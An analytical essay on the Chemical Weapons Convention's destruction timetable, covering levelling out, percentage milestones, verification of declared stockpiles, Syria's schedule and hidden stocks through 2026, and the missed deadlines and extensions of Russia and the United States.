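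The last three years are the weakest part of the schedule. A state may have 55 per cent of its Category 1 weapons left at the end of year seven, and the next deadline is the final one. Between those deadlines, the rule does not even keep the stockpiles in proportion. Without either state missing a deadline in years eight or nine, the middle holder could destroy its remaining 16,500 tonnes steadily while the largest holder did nothing until year ten. The largest holder would then have a third more than the middle one at the end of year seven, twice as much a year later, and four times as much at the end of year nine (22,000 tonnes against 5,500).

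No government could plausibly destroy 22,000 tonnes in a single year, so the others would have good reason to suspect that the largest holder would be late. They would also see its annual plans and reports. But they could not point to a missed milestone, and the middle holder would have to keep destroying its own weapons. In January 1992 the negotiators had a draft with a quota for every year, but by June they had dropped the quotas for the years in which that protection mattered most.

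The negotiators may have had little choice but to accept a slow schedule. If Russia had stayed outside the Convention, it would have had no deadline for destroying its 40,000 tonnes, and the United States might well have stayed out too. A small holder was safer with a slow schedule that included Russia than with a levelling schedule without it. It is harder to see why the negotiators kept the sentence about levelling out.

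### Reading the phrase after the ceiling had gone

The American analysis interprets levelling out to mean that states with larger stockpiles must destroy a larger amount each year, so that all finish together by the end of year ten. This interpretation fits the numbers in paragraph 17 and rules out equal annual quantities for all states.

This reading is unconvincing as an account of what the negotiators meant. They hardly needed a principle to exclude an option that had no known supporters. In 1989 delegations had promised levelling out to a government that was worried about the years before destruction was complete. If stockpiles become level only when they all reach zero, that promise adds nothing to a ten-year deadline with no interim percentages.

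The same document may contain a trace of the older schedule. Its comments on paragraph 17 put the end of phase 3 after seven years, as the treaty does, but its comments on paragraph 21, which lets states propose changes to the early phases, put it after eight. The abandoned ceiling was set for year eight. The discrepancy could be a simple slip, but someone who had worked with the earlier drafts could easily make it.

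The sentence could still have some legal use. When the Executive Council reviews a state's general plan, it applies paragraphs 15 to 19, which include the sentence, so a Council member could argue that a plan to keep all nerve agent until year seven meets the percentages but violates the principle. The argument would probably fail, because paragraph 15 describes what the order of destruction "is based on" and does not itself impose a duty on any state. Even if the Council accepted the argument, it could only consult the state.

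### The rule for production facilities

The Convention also requires states to destroy the plants that made their chemical weapons, and for these the negotiators kept a limit on the capacity that may remain at the end of each period. In Part V of the Verification Annex, paragraph 28 repeats the considerations of paragraph 15 almost word for word, including the sentence on levelling out. Paragraph 29 lets each state choose which plants to destroy in each period, provided that it meets the limit by the end.

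Paragraph 30 covers plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals and measures them by production capacity, the tonnes of agent they could make in a year. States that joined at the start have three destruction periods: years two to five, six to eight, and nine and ten. The parties must agree on "appropriate" levels of capacity for the end of year eight. A state with capacity above its level destroys half the excess in the first period and half in the second, then eliminates its remaining capacity in the third. Paragraph 31 requires plants that made other chemicals to be eliminated by the end of year five.

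Suppose three states could make 5,000, 3,000 and 200 agent tonnes a year, and the parties agree on a common level of 200. The largest producer has 4,800 tonnes of excess capacity, so it destroys 2,400 in each of the first two periods. The middle one destroys 1,400 in each. The smallest must start destroying its plants within a year of joining, like every other state, but because it has no excess, it has no set amount to destroy until year nine. The table also shows what happens if the parties set each state's level at 20 per cent of its original capacity.

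| Most capacity that may be left, agent tonnes a year | Common level of 200 | Level of 20 per cent for each state |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 / 3,000 / 200 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 200 |
| End of year 5 | 2,600 / 1,600 / 200 | 3,000 / 1,800 / 120 |
| End of year 8 | 200 / 200 / 200 | 1,000 / 600 / 40 |
| End of year 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

A common level for all producers would level out capacity in the sense the negotiators first gave the term. If the level is instead a percentage of each producer's capacity, the rule works like the one for stockpiles, and the largest producer has twenty-five times the capacity of the smallest until year ten. The treaty allows either, since it uses both "levels" in the plural and "the relevant level", without giving a figure.

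The American analysis supports both versions within a few pages. It first explains levelling out as destroying "the same proportion" of capacity as other states throughout the period, which fits only the percentage version. It then calls the agreed levels a mechanism for levelling out each state's capacity, which makes more sense if the level is common to all. The Preparatory Commission, the body that prepared for the treaty's entry into force, was expected to develop the figures, and the Conference of the States Parties to approve them. Both the treaty and the analysis predate that decision, so neither can show which version the OPCW was to apply.

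The ceiling may have survived in Part V because what Russia wanted for its plants did not require a change to the levels. Russia needed time to destroy its weapons, so the negotiators rewrote the timetable for them. For its plants, according to the chairman's note, it wanted permission to convert some to civilian use. The compromise lets a state request conversion in cases of compelling need, within four years of joining. A converted plant may never make Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and inspectors have access to it at any time.

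Unequal production capacity is also less dangerous than unequal stockpiles. States must shut their plants down within 90 days of joining, by disconnecting equipment and blocking pipes, and inspectors check the closure within the following month. A state with 1,000 tonnes of spare annual capacity would have to reopen a closed plant and run it for some time before it had a weapon to use, whereas a state with 1,000 tonnes of filled shells could use them the same day. The Convention therefore provides for a ceiling on production capacity but not on stockpiles, although a small holder needed a stockpile ceiling more and France and others had asked for one.

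A very low level would have created a practical problem. Some states might convert old production plants into destruction plants, and under paragraph 30 these still count towards capacity. If the largest producer used a plant with a former capacity of 1,000 tonnes to destroy its stockpile, a common level of 200 would force it to demolish that plant by the end of year eight. At that point, paragraph 17 would still allow the state to have more than half its weapons left to destroy.

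## Checking a milestone when the declared total may be wrong

To check whether a state has destroyed 45 per cent of its chemical weapons, the OPCW needs to know how much the state has destroyed and how much it had at the start. Inspectors watch the destruction, so they can measure the amount destroyed closely. The starting total comes from the state's own declaration, and routine inspections test it only at the sites the state has listed.

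The declaration gives quantities, locations and a detailed inventory. Under the rules in the FAS text, the state lists the type, calibre and number of its filled munitions, and the nominal weight of chemical in each. After submitting the declaration, it may take weapons out of storage only to destroy them. It can continue maintenance under monitoring but may not replace old agent with fresh.

Inspectors then visit the sites to make a baseline inventory. They count the munitions, identify the chemicals and choose which items to sample, attaching tags that reveal tampering. After the count they remove their seals unless the two sides agree otherwise, then rely on monitoring instruments and repeat visits at 48 hours' notice. They may have to wait until the end of destruction for a sample from a tagged item, presumably because opening an old shell is dangerous without special equipment. For some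 munitions, the declared nominal weight may therefore be the best available figure for years.

The Technical Secretariat drafts an inspection plan at least 270 days before a destruction plant starts operating, visits the plant at least 240 days before, and installs and tests its instruments in the last 60 days. Once the plant is running, the state must give the inspectors at least four hours' notice of every shipment from storage. The inspectors know from the state's annual plan what should arrive. They check the load on arrival, watch the destruction, and examine the end product and the crushed or cut metal parts. The state reports the amount destroyed each year, and the Secretariat confirms it.

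These checks make it hard to divert declared weapons. If a state has declared 1,000 tonnes and destroyed 450, inspectors should find 550 in storage or on the way to the plant. If they find only 530, someone has removed 20 tonnes or the original count was wrong. But if the state never declared some of its weapons, the figures for the rest will still add up.

### Six hundred hidden tonnes

Suppose the smallest of the three invented states has 1,600 agent tonnes, but declares 1,000 and hides 600. Its largest rival declares all of its 40,000 tonnes. Both then destroy the minimum the Convention requires.

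| End of year | Rival's stockpile, tonnes | Hidden stock as a share of it | Share the small state reports destroyed | Share it has really destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40,000 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 39,600 | 1.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1.9% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 22,000 | 2.7% | 45% | 28.1% |
| 10 | 0 | No counterpart | 100% | 62.5% |

At the start, the hidden stock barely affects the balance between the two states, and after year seven it is still very small compared with the rival's 22,000 tonnes. Once the rival reaches zero, the small state is the only one of the three with chemical weapons, and its 600 tonnes are within the range that Morel seems to have considered the smallest useful arsenal. Cheating therefore becomes more valuable as destruction proceeds on schedule. The United States wanted to keep 2 per cent as insurance for the same reason.

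Levelling makes this problem arise earlier. The abandoned draft of January 1992 would have limited the rival to 500 tonnes at the end of year eight, so the hidden stock would have been larger than the rival's whole arsenal two years before destruction was due to finish. A ceiling protects states with small stockpiles from those with large ones, but it also requires governments to trust each other's declarations sooner.

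Cheating also becomes riskier. During the destruction period, a state can explain a stray shell as a clerical error or part of a shipment. After year ten, any usable chemical shell is a violation unless the state has an extension or has only just found the shell. A secret arsenal also cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. It is more useful for a surprise attack, or as a reserve to reveal in a crisis.

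A government has to decide at the beginning whether to cheat, because its declaration is due within 30 days. If it later regrets cheating, the percentage milestones discourage it from confessing. Suppose the small state admits to the 600 tonnes at the end of year seven. It has destroyed 450 tonnes of a corrected total of 1,600, or 28 per cent, so it has missed the 45 per cent milestone. Paragraph 17 contains no separate timetable for weapons that a state declares late. Giving such weapons their own deadline would make honest corrections easier, but it would also make it less risky to hide weapons at first and declare them later.

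Inspectors can test a declared total against other records. States must declare transfers of chemical weapons since 1946 if they exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. If a supplier reports sending 200 tonnes and the recipient can account for only 120, one of them has to explain the other 80. Inspectors can also compare the declared stockpile with what the declared plants could have made.

Such checks work better for states with small stockpiles. If inspectors could reconstruct past production to within 2 per cent, the margin of error would be 32 tonnes for the state that really had 1,600. For a state with 40,000 tonnes, it would be 800 tonnes, enough to hide the 600 tonnes.

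### Albania and Libya

A declaration can be wrong without any intent to deceive. Albania was among the Convention's original parties and declared no chemical weapons. In 2002 its officials found about 16 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard, that the former communist government had left in a bunker. Albania declared the stock in 2003 and had destroyed it by 2007.

Libya's omission is harder to excuse. When it joined in 2004, Muammar Gaddafi's government declared about 25 tonnes of mustard in bulk containers and more than 3,000 empty bombs, which it quickly crushed. The civil war of 2011 interrupted the destruction of the mustard. After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities reported a further stock that included several hundred munitions filled with mustard, mainly artillery shells. These added little to the tonnage, but they were ready to fire, whereas the mustard declared in 2004 would first have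 had to be loaded into weapons. Libya had destroyed all of its mustard by early 2014.

### A separate schedule for Syria

Libya joined before the ten-year period ended in April 2007, so the ordinary timetable applied to it. For a state that joins later, every date in that timetable has passed. Article IV(8) requires such a state to destroy its weapons as soon as possible and has the Executive Council set the "order of destruction and procedures for stringent verification". The Council does not have to use the percentages or the principle of levelling out. This rule applied to Iraq, which joined in 2009 with the remains of Saddam Hussein's programme sealed in two bunkers and finished destroying them in 2018.

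Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, during a civil war and under the threat of American air strikes. In August, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin had killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and on 27 September the Council turned it into a legal schedule. The OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gave Syria five weeks to destroy its equipment for producing, mixing and filling chemical weapons. Syria had to eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. The OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), a second decision adopted on 15 November, specified the later steps.

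| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2013 | Destroy production, mixing and filling equipment |
| 15 December 2013 | Destroy mixing and filling facilities that still have their equipment |
| 31 December 2013 | Remove mustard and key binary components from Syria |
| 15 January 2014 | Destroy plants with intact or disconnected production lines |
| 31 January 2014 | Destroy unfilled munitions in Syria |
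| 5 February 2014 | Remove all other declared chemicals except isopropanol |
| 15 February 2014 | Destroy plants with dismantled equipment |
| 1 March 2014 | Destroy isopropanol and leftover mustard in containers, in Syria |
| 15 March 2014 | Destroy the remaining production facilities |
| 31 March 2014 | Destroy the mustard and key binary components abroad |
| 30 June 2014 | Finish destroying the other chemicals abroad |

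The Council's first priority was to stop Syria from making or loading more weapons. The most dangerous chemicals came next, as China had wanted for everyone in the 1980s. This order is nearly the reverse of the one in paragraph 17, which lets the original parties keep most of their nerve agent and mustard until after year seven. *Not so dead lines*, an article on the chemical disarmament blog The Trench, points out that the November decision does not use the Convention's term "category". People inside the OPCW spoke of "Priority 1" and "Priority 2" chemicals, according to which had to leave Syria first.

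The treatment of isopropanol shows how practical the order was. This alcohol reacts with the key component, DF, to form sarin. Paragraph 18 requires a state to destroy both components of a binary weapon in step, but the Council let Syria keep its isopropanol two months longer than its DF. Anyone can buy isopropanol, and it can't be used to make sarin this way without DF.

Several of Syria's milestones required it to remove chemicals from the country before they were destroyed. Syria could hardly build destruction plants during a war, and it had itself proposed destroying the chemicals abroad. Under the November decision, Syria still owned the chemicals after they left but no longer had possession, jurisdiction or control. For Syria's neighbours, the date of removal mattered more than the date of destruction. The original parties could not do this, because the Convention bans the transfer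 of chemical weapons to anyone. For Syria, the UN Security Council specifically authorised other states to transport and destroy them.

The OPCW's Council did not have to worry about levelling because it was disarming one state, Syria, whose programme had become an international emergency. The schedule made no allowance for Syria's fear of its rivals. Israel had signed the Convention but not ratified it, and Egypt had done neither. In return for disarming, Syria got relief from the threat of attack. According to the UN Security Council's *Syria* (2013), the resolution adopted on 27 September threatened Syria, if it did not comply, with measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. The OPCW's Council also undertook to meet within 24 hours of any report of delay. Both of its decisions state that they set no precedent.

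Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It met the first deadline, and Rappler reported that all the chemicals were under seal before 1 November. But the first shipment left on 7 January 2014, a week after the deadline for removing the most dangerous chemicals, and the last left on 23 June, four and a half months after the deadline for the rest. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised the mustard and the DF at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with other chemicals, and the last plant finished in January 2016, less than two and a half years after the whole job began.

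### What Syria had not declared

By the Convention's measure for milestones, Syria had by then destroyed 100 per cent of its declared chemicals. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Yet the OPCW's monthly report of May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), concludes that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

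The Secretariat had been questioning Syria's declaration since 2014. Of the 26 issues it raised, Syria resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agent and munitions that Syria had not declared or that inspectors could not verify. Three chemical attacks in March 2017, more than a year after the last declared chemicals had been destroyed, were more direct evidence that the declaration was incomplete. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties suspended several of its rights under the Convention.

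Syria's government continued to obstruct the inspectors. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes how the government moved cylinders without authorisation and ignored the OPCW's request for an explanation. Syria also refused a visa to an OPCW team member who had visited many times in the previous seven years.

The Assad government fell in December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, went to Damascus for what he called "a reset", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors returned in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information pointing to over 100 more. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

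The search also showed that an undeclared stock has little protection after it is found. Early in 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area that the authorities had reported to the Secretariat, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Storage rules and regular inspections apply to declared weapons, so inspectors depend largely on local guards between a stock's discovery and its declaration.

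The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visited several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast and found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The Council had ordered Syria in September 2013 to list every type of munition it had, filled and unfilled, and the quantity of each.

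The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Syria then amended its declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were unfilled Category 3 weapons, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no agent.

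The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference on 24 November that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Syrian state news agency report, adds that inspectors had identified more suspected production or weapons equipment early that month. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), from the same agency, reports that the day before her speech, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification. News accounts of Dallafior's speech mention only the bombs, so the minister's claim needs confirmation.

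Nobody yet knows how much Syria left out. At a Security Council meeting in June, France said that the discoveries were only beginning to reveal the hidden programme. Syria has since handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). Threats in the region have also interrupted the work. The OPCW withdrew its staff in March 2026 and resumed deployments only after security improved.

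Newly found weapons may be too damaged to move to a purpose-built plant. In October 2025 the Council therefore approved faster destruction on site in exceptional cases. Plans for such destruction must protect workers and the environment, allow inspectors to verify the result and preserve evidence of past attacks. Destroying weapons quickly can conflict with preserving evidence, because investigators can no longer use a destroyed rocket to trace who fired others like it.

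### Searching beyond the declared sites

The Convention's strongest tool against hidden stocks is the challenge inspection. Another party can request one at any location on the suspected state's territory, declared or not, and the suspected state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

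The suspected state still has some time to react. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site, which can add up to five days. Inspectors monitor traffic leaving the site for part of this time, and a state would struggle to empty large storage tanks and clean up the traces. But it could move a few dozen bombs by lorry before the inspectors arrived. The state may also cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter, although it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

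No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to name a place, which may expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors found nothing there, the result would embarrass the government and help the suspect. The government may also fear that it will be inspected in return. Governments have preferred private questions and consultations, which the Convention also provides for. The longer they go without using challenge inspections, the more any request will look like a public accusation.

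Syria is a good test of how much a challenge inspection could have achieved, because the Council's first decision gave inspectors even broader rights there than such an inspection would have. Syria had to grant them an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". Inspectors also had to inspect any site that another party named as part of the programme, unless the director-general considered this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. They had these powers for more than eleven years under the Assad government, but reached the bombs and rockets only after it fell.

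The right to enter any building is of limited use if inspectors do not know which one to choose. In 2026 they had documents, interviews with former weapons experts and a government that wanted them to succeed. A schedule could improve their chances of choosing correctly by requiring states to hand over production records and make their weapons scientists available for interviews at the start, before the large cuts. A state determined to cheat could still forge the records and coach the scientists, but it would have to get many more people to tell the same story.

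If questions and inspections fail, the Conference can suspend a state's rights, and the Council can take a serious case to the UN. The OPCW tried both with Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto any punishment in the Security Council, and the 2021 suspension did not persuade Assad's government to declare the missing weapons.

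## What happens when a party falls behind

Russia was required to destroy 1 per cent of its Category 1 chemical weapons by 29 April 2000, but by then it had not yet opened a plant that could destroy them. The Convention's drafters had expected delays, and paragraphs 20 to 28 of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex set out what a late state must do and how much extra time it can get.

A state could propose different percentages for the three intermediate deadlines if exceptional circumstances beyond its control prevented it from meeting them. It had to do so within 120 days of the Convention's entry into force, by 27 August 1997. The negotiators had slowed the schedule largely for Russia's benefit, but Russia did not ratify until November 1997, after the period for proposals had ended.

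After that, a state that expects to miss an intermediate deadline must request an extension at least 180 days in advance. Under the FAS text, it must explain the delay in detail and say how it will meet the next deadline.

An extension moves one deadline and leaves the later ones unchanged. Suppose the largest of the three invented states, with 40,000 agent tonnes, gets an extra year to destroy its first 20 per cent and reaches 8,000 tonnes at the end of year six. It must still have destroyed 18,000 tonnes, or 45 per cent, by the end of year seven, so it has to destroy 10,000 tonnes in twelve months. That is twice the annual rate needed by a state on schedule in that phase. The rule stops a state from turning one delay into a permanently slower schedule. But a state that is late because it has too few plants can hardly double its pace, so it will probably have to ask for another extension.

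To extend the final deadline, a state had to apply by the end of year nine, with a detailed plan for the extra period. The Conference may grant only the shortest extension necessary, and never beyond year fifteen, which ended on 29 April 2012. The Council attaches conditions, such as additional verification, and the state must report on its progress every 90 days. The procedure covers only Category 1, and the annex has no equivalent for the less dangerous categories, which had to be destroyed by the end of year five.

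None of these paragraphs lets a party that is on schedule slow down. Article IV(10) of the 1990 US–Soviet agreement would have allowed a party to wait for a rival that had fallen behind, but the Convention has no such clause. If the largest of the invented states gets five more years, the smallest must still destroy its last shell by the end of year ten, when its rival may have thousands of tonnes left. The small state can vote against the extension, but a two-thirds majority can overrule it. To keep some of its weapons until the other side catches up, it would have to withdraw from the Convention, which it can do on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

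### The record of the first five possessors

Five of the states that had joined the convention by the end of 1997 turned out to have chemical weapons. All five missed the 29 April 2007 deadline for destroying them.

| State | Declared stockpile, tonnes | Final deadline after any extension | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 | 29 April 2012 | 27 September 2017 |
| United States | 28,000 | 29 April 2012 | 7 July 2023 |
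| India | 1,044 | 28 April 2009 | March 2009 |
| South Korea | 602 | 31 December 2008 | July 2008 |
| Albania | 16 | 29 April 2007 (no extension) | 11 July 2007 |

The tonnages for the three small holders come from *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker, 2007), a study for the German research institute SWP. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article in an American law journal, cites an estimate of about 2,000 tonnes each for India and South Korea. The lower figures fit better with the OPCW's mid-2007 total of 71,330 tonnes for all declared stockpiles. South Korea insisted on confidentiality, so the OPCW titled the document on its extension *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006).

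The Conference granted the four extensions together in December 2006. India's extension, set out in OPCW's *Request by India for an Extension of the Deadline* (2006), came with reporting conditions, and India finished about a month early. Albania never applied for an extension. Two days before the deadline, with only 38 per cent of its stock destroyed, it told the Council that it would be late because of technical trouble with its incinerator and bad weather. The Council accepted that the causes were beyond Albania's control and asked it to finish as soon as possible. Albania took ten more weeks to finish.

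States with small stockpiles thus disarmed years before those with large ones. Morel, the French ambassador, had warned in 1987 that a few states would end up with nearly all the remaining weapons, and from March 2009 Russia and the United States held almost all that was left of the declared stockpiles.

The two largest holders were also badly out of step with each other.

| Share of Category 1 destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
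|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | April 2000 | On time | April 2003 |
| 20 per cent | April 2002 | On time | April 2007 |
| 45 per cent | April 2004 | Mid-2007 | Late 2009 |
| 100 per cent | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

Russia's first plant, at Gorny, opened in December 2002 and destroyed the first 1 per cent of the country's stockpile within a few months. The Conference also had to postpone Russia's later milestones, to April 2007 for 20 per cent and the end of 2009 for 45 per cent. Russia met both new dates. The United States needed an extension only for the 45 per cent milestone and the final deadline.

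Converting the percentages into tonnes shows how far the two stockpiles diverged. The 2010 figures come from the law journal article, and the 2011 figures come from the OPCW's annual report.

| Date | United States, tonnes left | Russia, tonnes left | Russian stockpile as a multiple of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | 28,000 | 40,000 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2007 | 15,400 | 32,000 | 2.1 |
| End of 2010 | 4,800 | 20,400 | 4.3 |
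| End of 2011 | 2,800 | 16,000 | 5.7 |
| October 2017 | No more than 2,800 | 0 | 0 |

If Russia and the United States had both kept to the minimum percentages, the Russian stockpile would have been 1.4 times the size of the American one at every milestone. Instead, that ratio quadrupled, and then Russia finished destroying its stockpile while the United States still had some left. The two stockpiles were never equal between 1997 and 2023, except perhaps for a moment when Russia's fell below the American one.

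### Which weapons each side destroyed first

The gap in nerve agent was wider than the gap in total tonnage. Blackwood divides the Russian stockpile into about 32,200 tonnes of nerve agent, mostly in artillery shells and aerial bombs, and 7,700 tonnes of older blister agents, mostly in bulk tanks. Russia began with the blister agents. Its first plant, at Gorny, destroyed mustard and lewisite, an arsenic compound from the First World War. The second, at Kambarka, opened in March 2006 and handled only lewisite. Russia's first large plant for nerve agent, at Maradykovsky, opened in September 2006. Russia therefore still had practically all of its declared nerve agent more than nine years after the Convention entered into force.

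The United States destroyed its weapons in a different order. It started on Johnston Atoll in 1990 with nerve and blister agents brought from Germany and Japan. In 1996 it opened a plant at its largest depot, Tooele in Utah, where the army destroyed the sarin first and the mustard last. The last two American sites were Pueblo in Colorado, with 2,600 short tons of mustard in munitions, and Blue Grass in Kentucky, with about 500 short tons of mixed agents. The last munition destroyed was a sarin rocket.

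Paragraph 17 lets a state with enough blister agent meet its early destruction percentages without destroying any nerve agent. Russia nearly did this, though probably for practical reasons. Agent in tanks is easier to process than agent in shells, and Russian munitions were welded shut, so the American method of taking shells apart in the reverse order of their assembly would not work on them. Germany also paid for much of the work at the two blister agent sites.

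There is some doubt about what counted as destroyed. Russian officials noted in 2006 that the first 10 per cent of the stockpile had taken eight years and the second 10 per cent only eight months. At Maradykovsky, workers neutralised the agent inside the bomb casings. Thränert and Tucker point out that the resulting liquid could in theory be turned back into the agent, so it still had to be incinerated, and Russia had not yet built the incinerators. The Convention defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" conversion. If Russia's 20 per cent in April 2007 included bombs that had been through only the first step, Russia met the milestone on a generous reading of that definition.

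### Why the plants were late

Russia was short of money from the start. According to Blackwood, its government delivered only 14 per cent of what it had promised the programme for 1995–97. In 1998 the prime minister promised 500 million roubles, but by late August the government had appropriated 84 million. The general in charge put the total cost at 5.36 billion dollars and said openly that Russia would need the five extra years. Other Russian experts reportedly expected the work to take 25 to 30 years. The chairwoman of the Duma's ecology committee called ratification a mistake and said keeping the weapons would be cheaper.

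Some Russians hoped to pay for destroying the lewisite by selling the arsenic in it, but Blackwood shows that this could not work. The lewisite could yield up to 2,300 tonnes of arsenic metal, which would have been worth 2.3 to 4.6 billion dollars at the 1,000 to 2,000 dollars a kilogram that semiconductor makers paid for the purest arsenic. But the world's two largest producers of such arsenic sold only 30 and 15 tonnes a year, so there was no market for 2,300, and the arsenic in old lewisite was far from pure. As crude metal it was worth about 1.6 million dollars.

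Foreign governments provided some of the missing money. Germany contributed 50 million euros to Gorny, and in 2002 the G8 countries pledged to raise up to 20 billion dollars over ten years for a wider programme that included chemical weapons. The United States allocated more than a billion dollars to a plant at Shchuchye, near the border with Kazakhstan. It chose the depot there because the shells were modern and small enough to carry, which suggests that it was more worried about theft than about the Russian army.

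Conditions on American aid, meant to put pressure on Russia, also delayed the destruction of nearly two million Russian nerve agent munitions. Russia did not meet the conditions Congress attached to the money for the plant at Shchuchye. Congress tried to cut off funding in 2000 and 2001, and held it up for nine months in 2002 before letting the president waive the conditions. Then in 2005 Russian subcontractors bid far more than expected and construction stopped. The plant's planned opening slipped from 2005 to 2009.

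Local opposition mattered in both countries. After the protests at Chapayevsk, Russian planners needed the approval of nearby communities and had to offer them clinics and better infrastructure. The governor of the region around Shchuchye insisted that the government deal with residents' worries before anyone built there. People had reason to distrust official promises. Tests in 1993–94 reportedly found arsenic at 8,500 times the permitted concentration in the soil around the old weapons factory at Chapayevsk.

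The United States could afford its destruction programme, although the estimated cost rose from 1.8 billion dollars in 1985 to more than 35 billion in 2007. Its main difficulty was how and where to destroy the weapons. The public opposed moving them across state lines, so the army planned a plant at every depot. The army preferred incineration, but that became politically unacceptable at several depots, and protesters and Congress made the army develop chemical neutralisation instead.

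Neutralisation also had problems. At Newport in Indiana, the army neutralised VX and wanted to send the liquid elsewhere for final treatment. Opponents blocked its treatment at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. The army then began secretly shipping the liquid through eight states to an incinerator in Texas, but protests and a lawsuit halted the shipments after two months. At Pueblo and Blue Grass, the change of method and the cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq delayed construction. In 2007 neither plant existed, and at the planned rate of spending Blue Grass would not finish until October 2023.

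The Senate had foreseen some of this when it set its conditions for ratification. Condition 27 of its resolution on the Convention required the president to explore alternatives to incineration, and to consult Congress about requesting an extension if a safer method would make the United States miss the deadline (Congressional Record, 1997).

### Beyond year fifteen

In April 2006, the United States applied for the longest extension the Convention allowed, but said "we do not expect to be able to meet" the new deadline either. The Conference could not set a later deadline, so it approved this one.

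That left the OPCW six years to decide what to do in 2012. The parties could not easily change the deadline. Thränert and Tucker explain that an amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties and fails if one votes against it. A simpler procedure for technical changes to the annexes would still have required consensus. The Council could also have found the two late states in breach of the Convention and referred them to the United Nations, but both have a veto in the Security Council. Thränert and Tucker preferred to follow the Albanian precedent, with the Council asking each late state to come into compliance by a new date.

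The Conference instead relied on its general power to promote the Convention's purpose and adopted OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which also covered Libya. The decision set no new deadline. Each late state had to finish destroying its weapons "in the shortest time possible" and name its own planned completion date. It had to report to the Council at every regular session and to the Conference every year. It also had to invite Council delegations to see its plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament. The director-general would report separately, based on the inspectors' findings.

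The decision does not call the delay a breach, and it notes that the reasons for it were unrelated to the three states' commitment to disarm. The law journal article describes the result as an informal non-compliance procedure, like those in environmental treaties, which are meant to return a state to compliance without accusing it. Its author took part in the last eighteen months of the Geneva negotiations and recalls no discussion of such a procedure. The negotiators may have thought that the rules on extensions were enough.

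OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) records that the Council approved the draft by 39 to 1 and the Conference adopted it by 101 to 1, with Iran opposed both times. India, South Korea and Albania, which had already given up their weapons, voted in favour in the Council. Iran's opposition shows why an amendment would have had no chance of passing.

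Russia set December 2015 as its completion date and finished destroying its declared chemical weapons 21 months late. The United States set September 2023 and finished two months early. Both missed the original deadline of April 2007, Russia by ten years and the United States by sixteen.

### Should the United States have waited for Russia?

The American debate of April 1997 was the clearest case of a country with a large chemical weapons stockpile considering whether to make its disarmament obligations depend on its rival's conduct. Condition 29 of the draft resolution would have stopped the president from ratifying until Russia had ratified the Convention, complied with the 1990 agreement, met its obligations under the 1989 Wyoming memorandum and ended all chemical weapons activities.

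Those who wanted conditions on Russia could point to its record. It had the world's largest stockpile, had not carried out the agreements it had already signed, and was reportedly developing new agents. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who opposed the treaty, doubted that ratifying first would persuade Russia to follow. Senators had heard that argument about START II, a nuclear weapons treaty that the Senate had approved and Russia still had not. Kyl also argued that governments that intend to cheat will either cheat or stay out, whatever a treaty requires.

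Supporters of the Convention thought the condition would backfire. One senator argued in the Congressional Record (1997) that it should be struck because it would let hardliners in the Duma decide whether the United States could join, and would give them an excuse not to ratify. If the United States joined, the senator argued, Russia would not want to leave it to run the new organisation alone. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist who had exposed the Soviet programme, had made the same argument in a letter to the senator. The senator added that the Convention was a better way to find out what Russia was doing, because the 1990 agreement allowed each side to keep 5,000 tonnes and had no challenge inspections.

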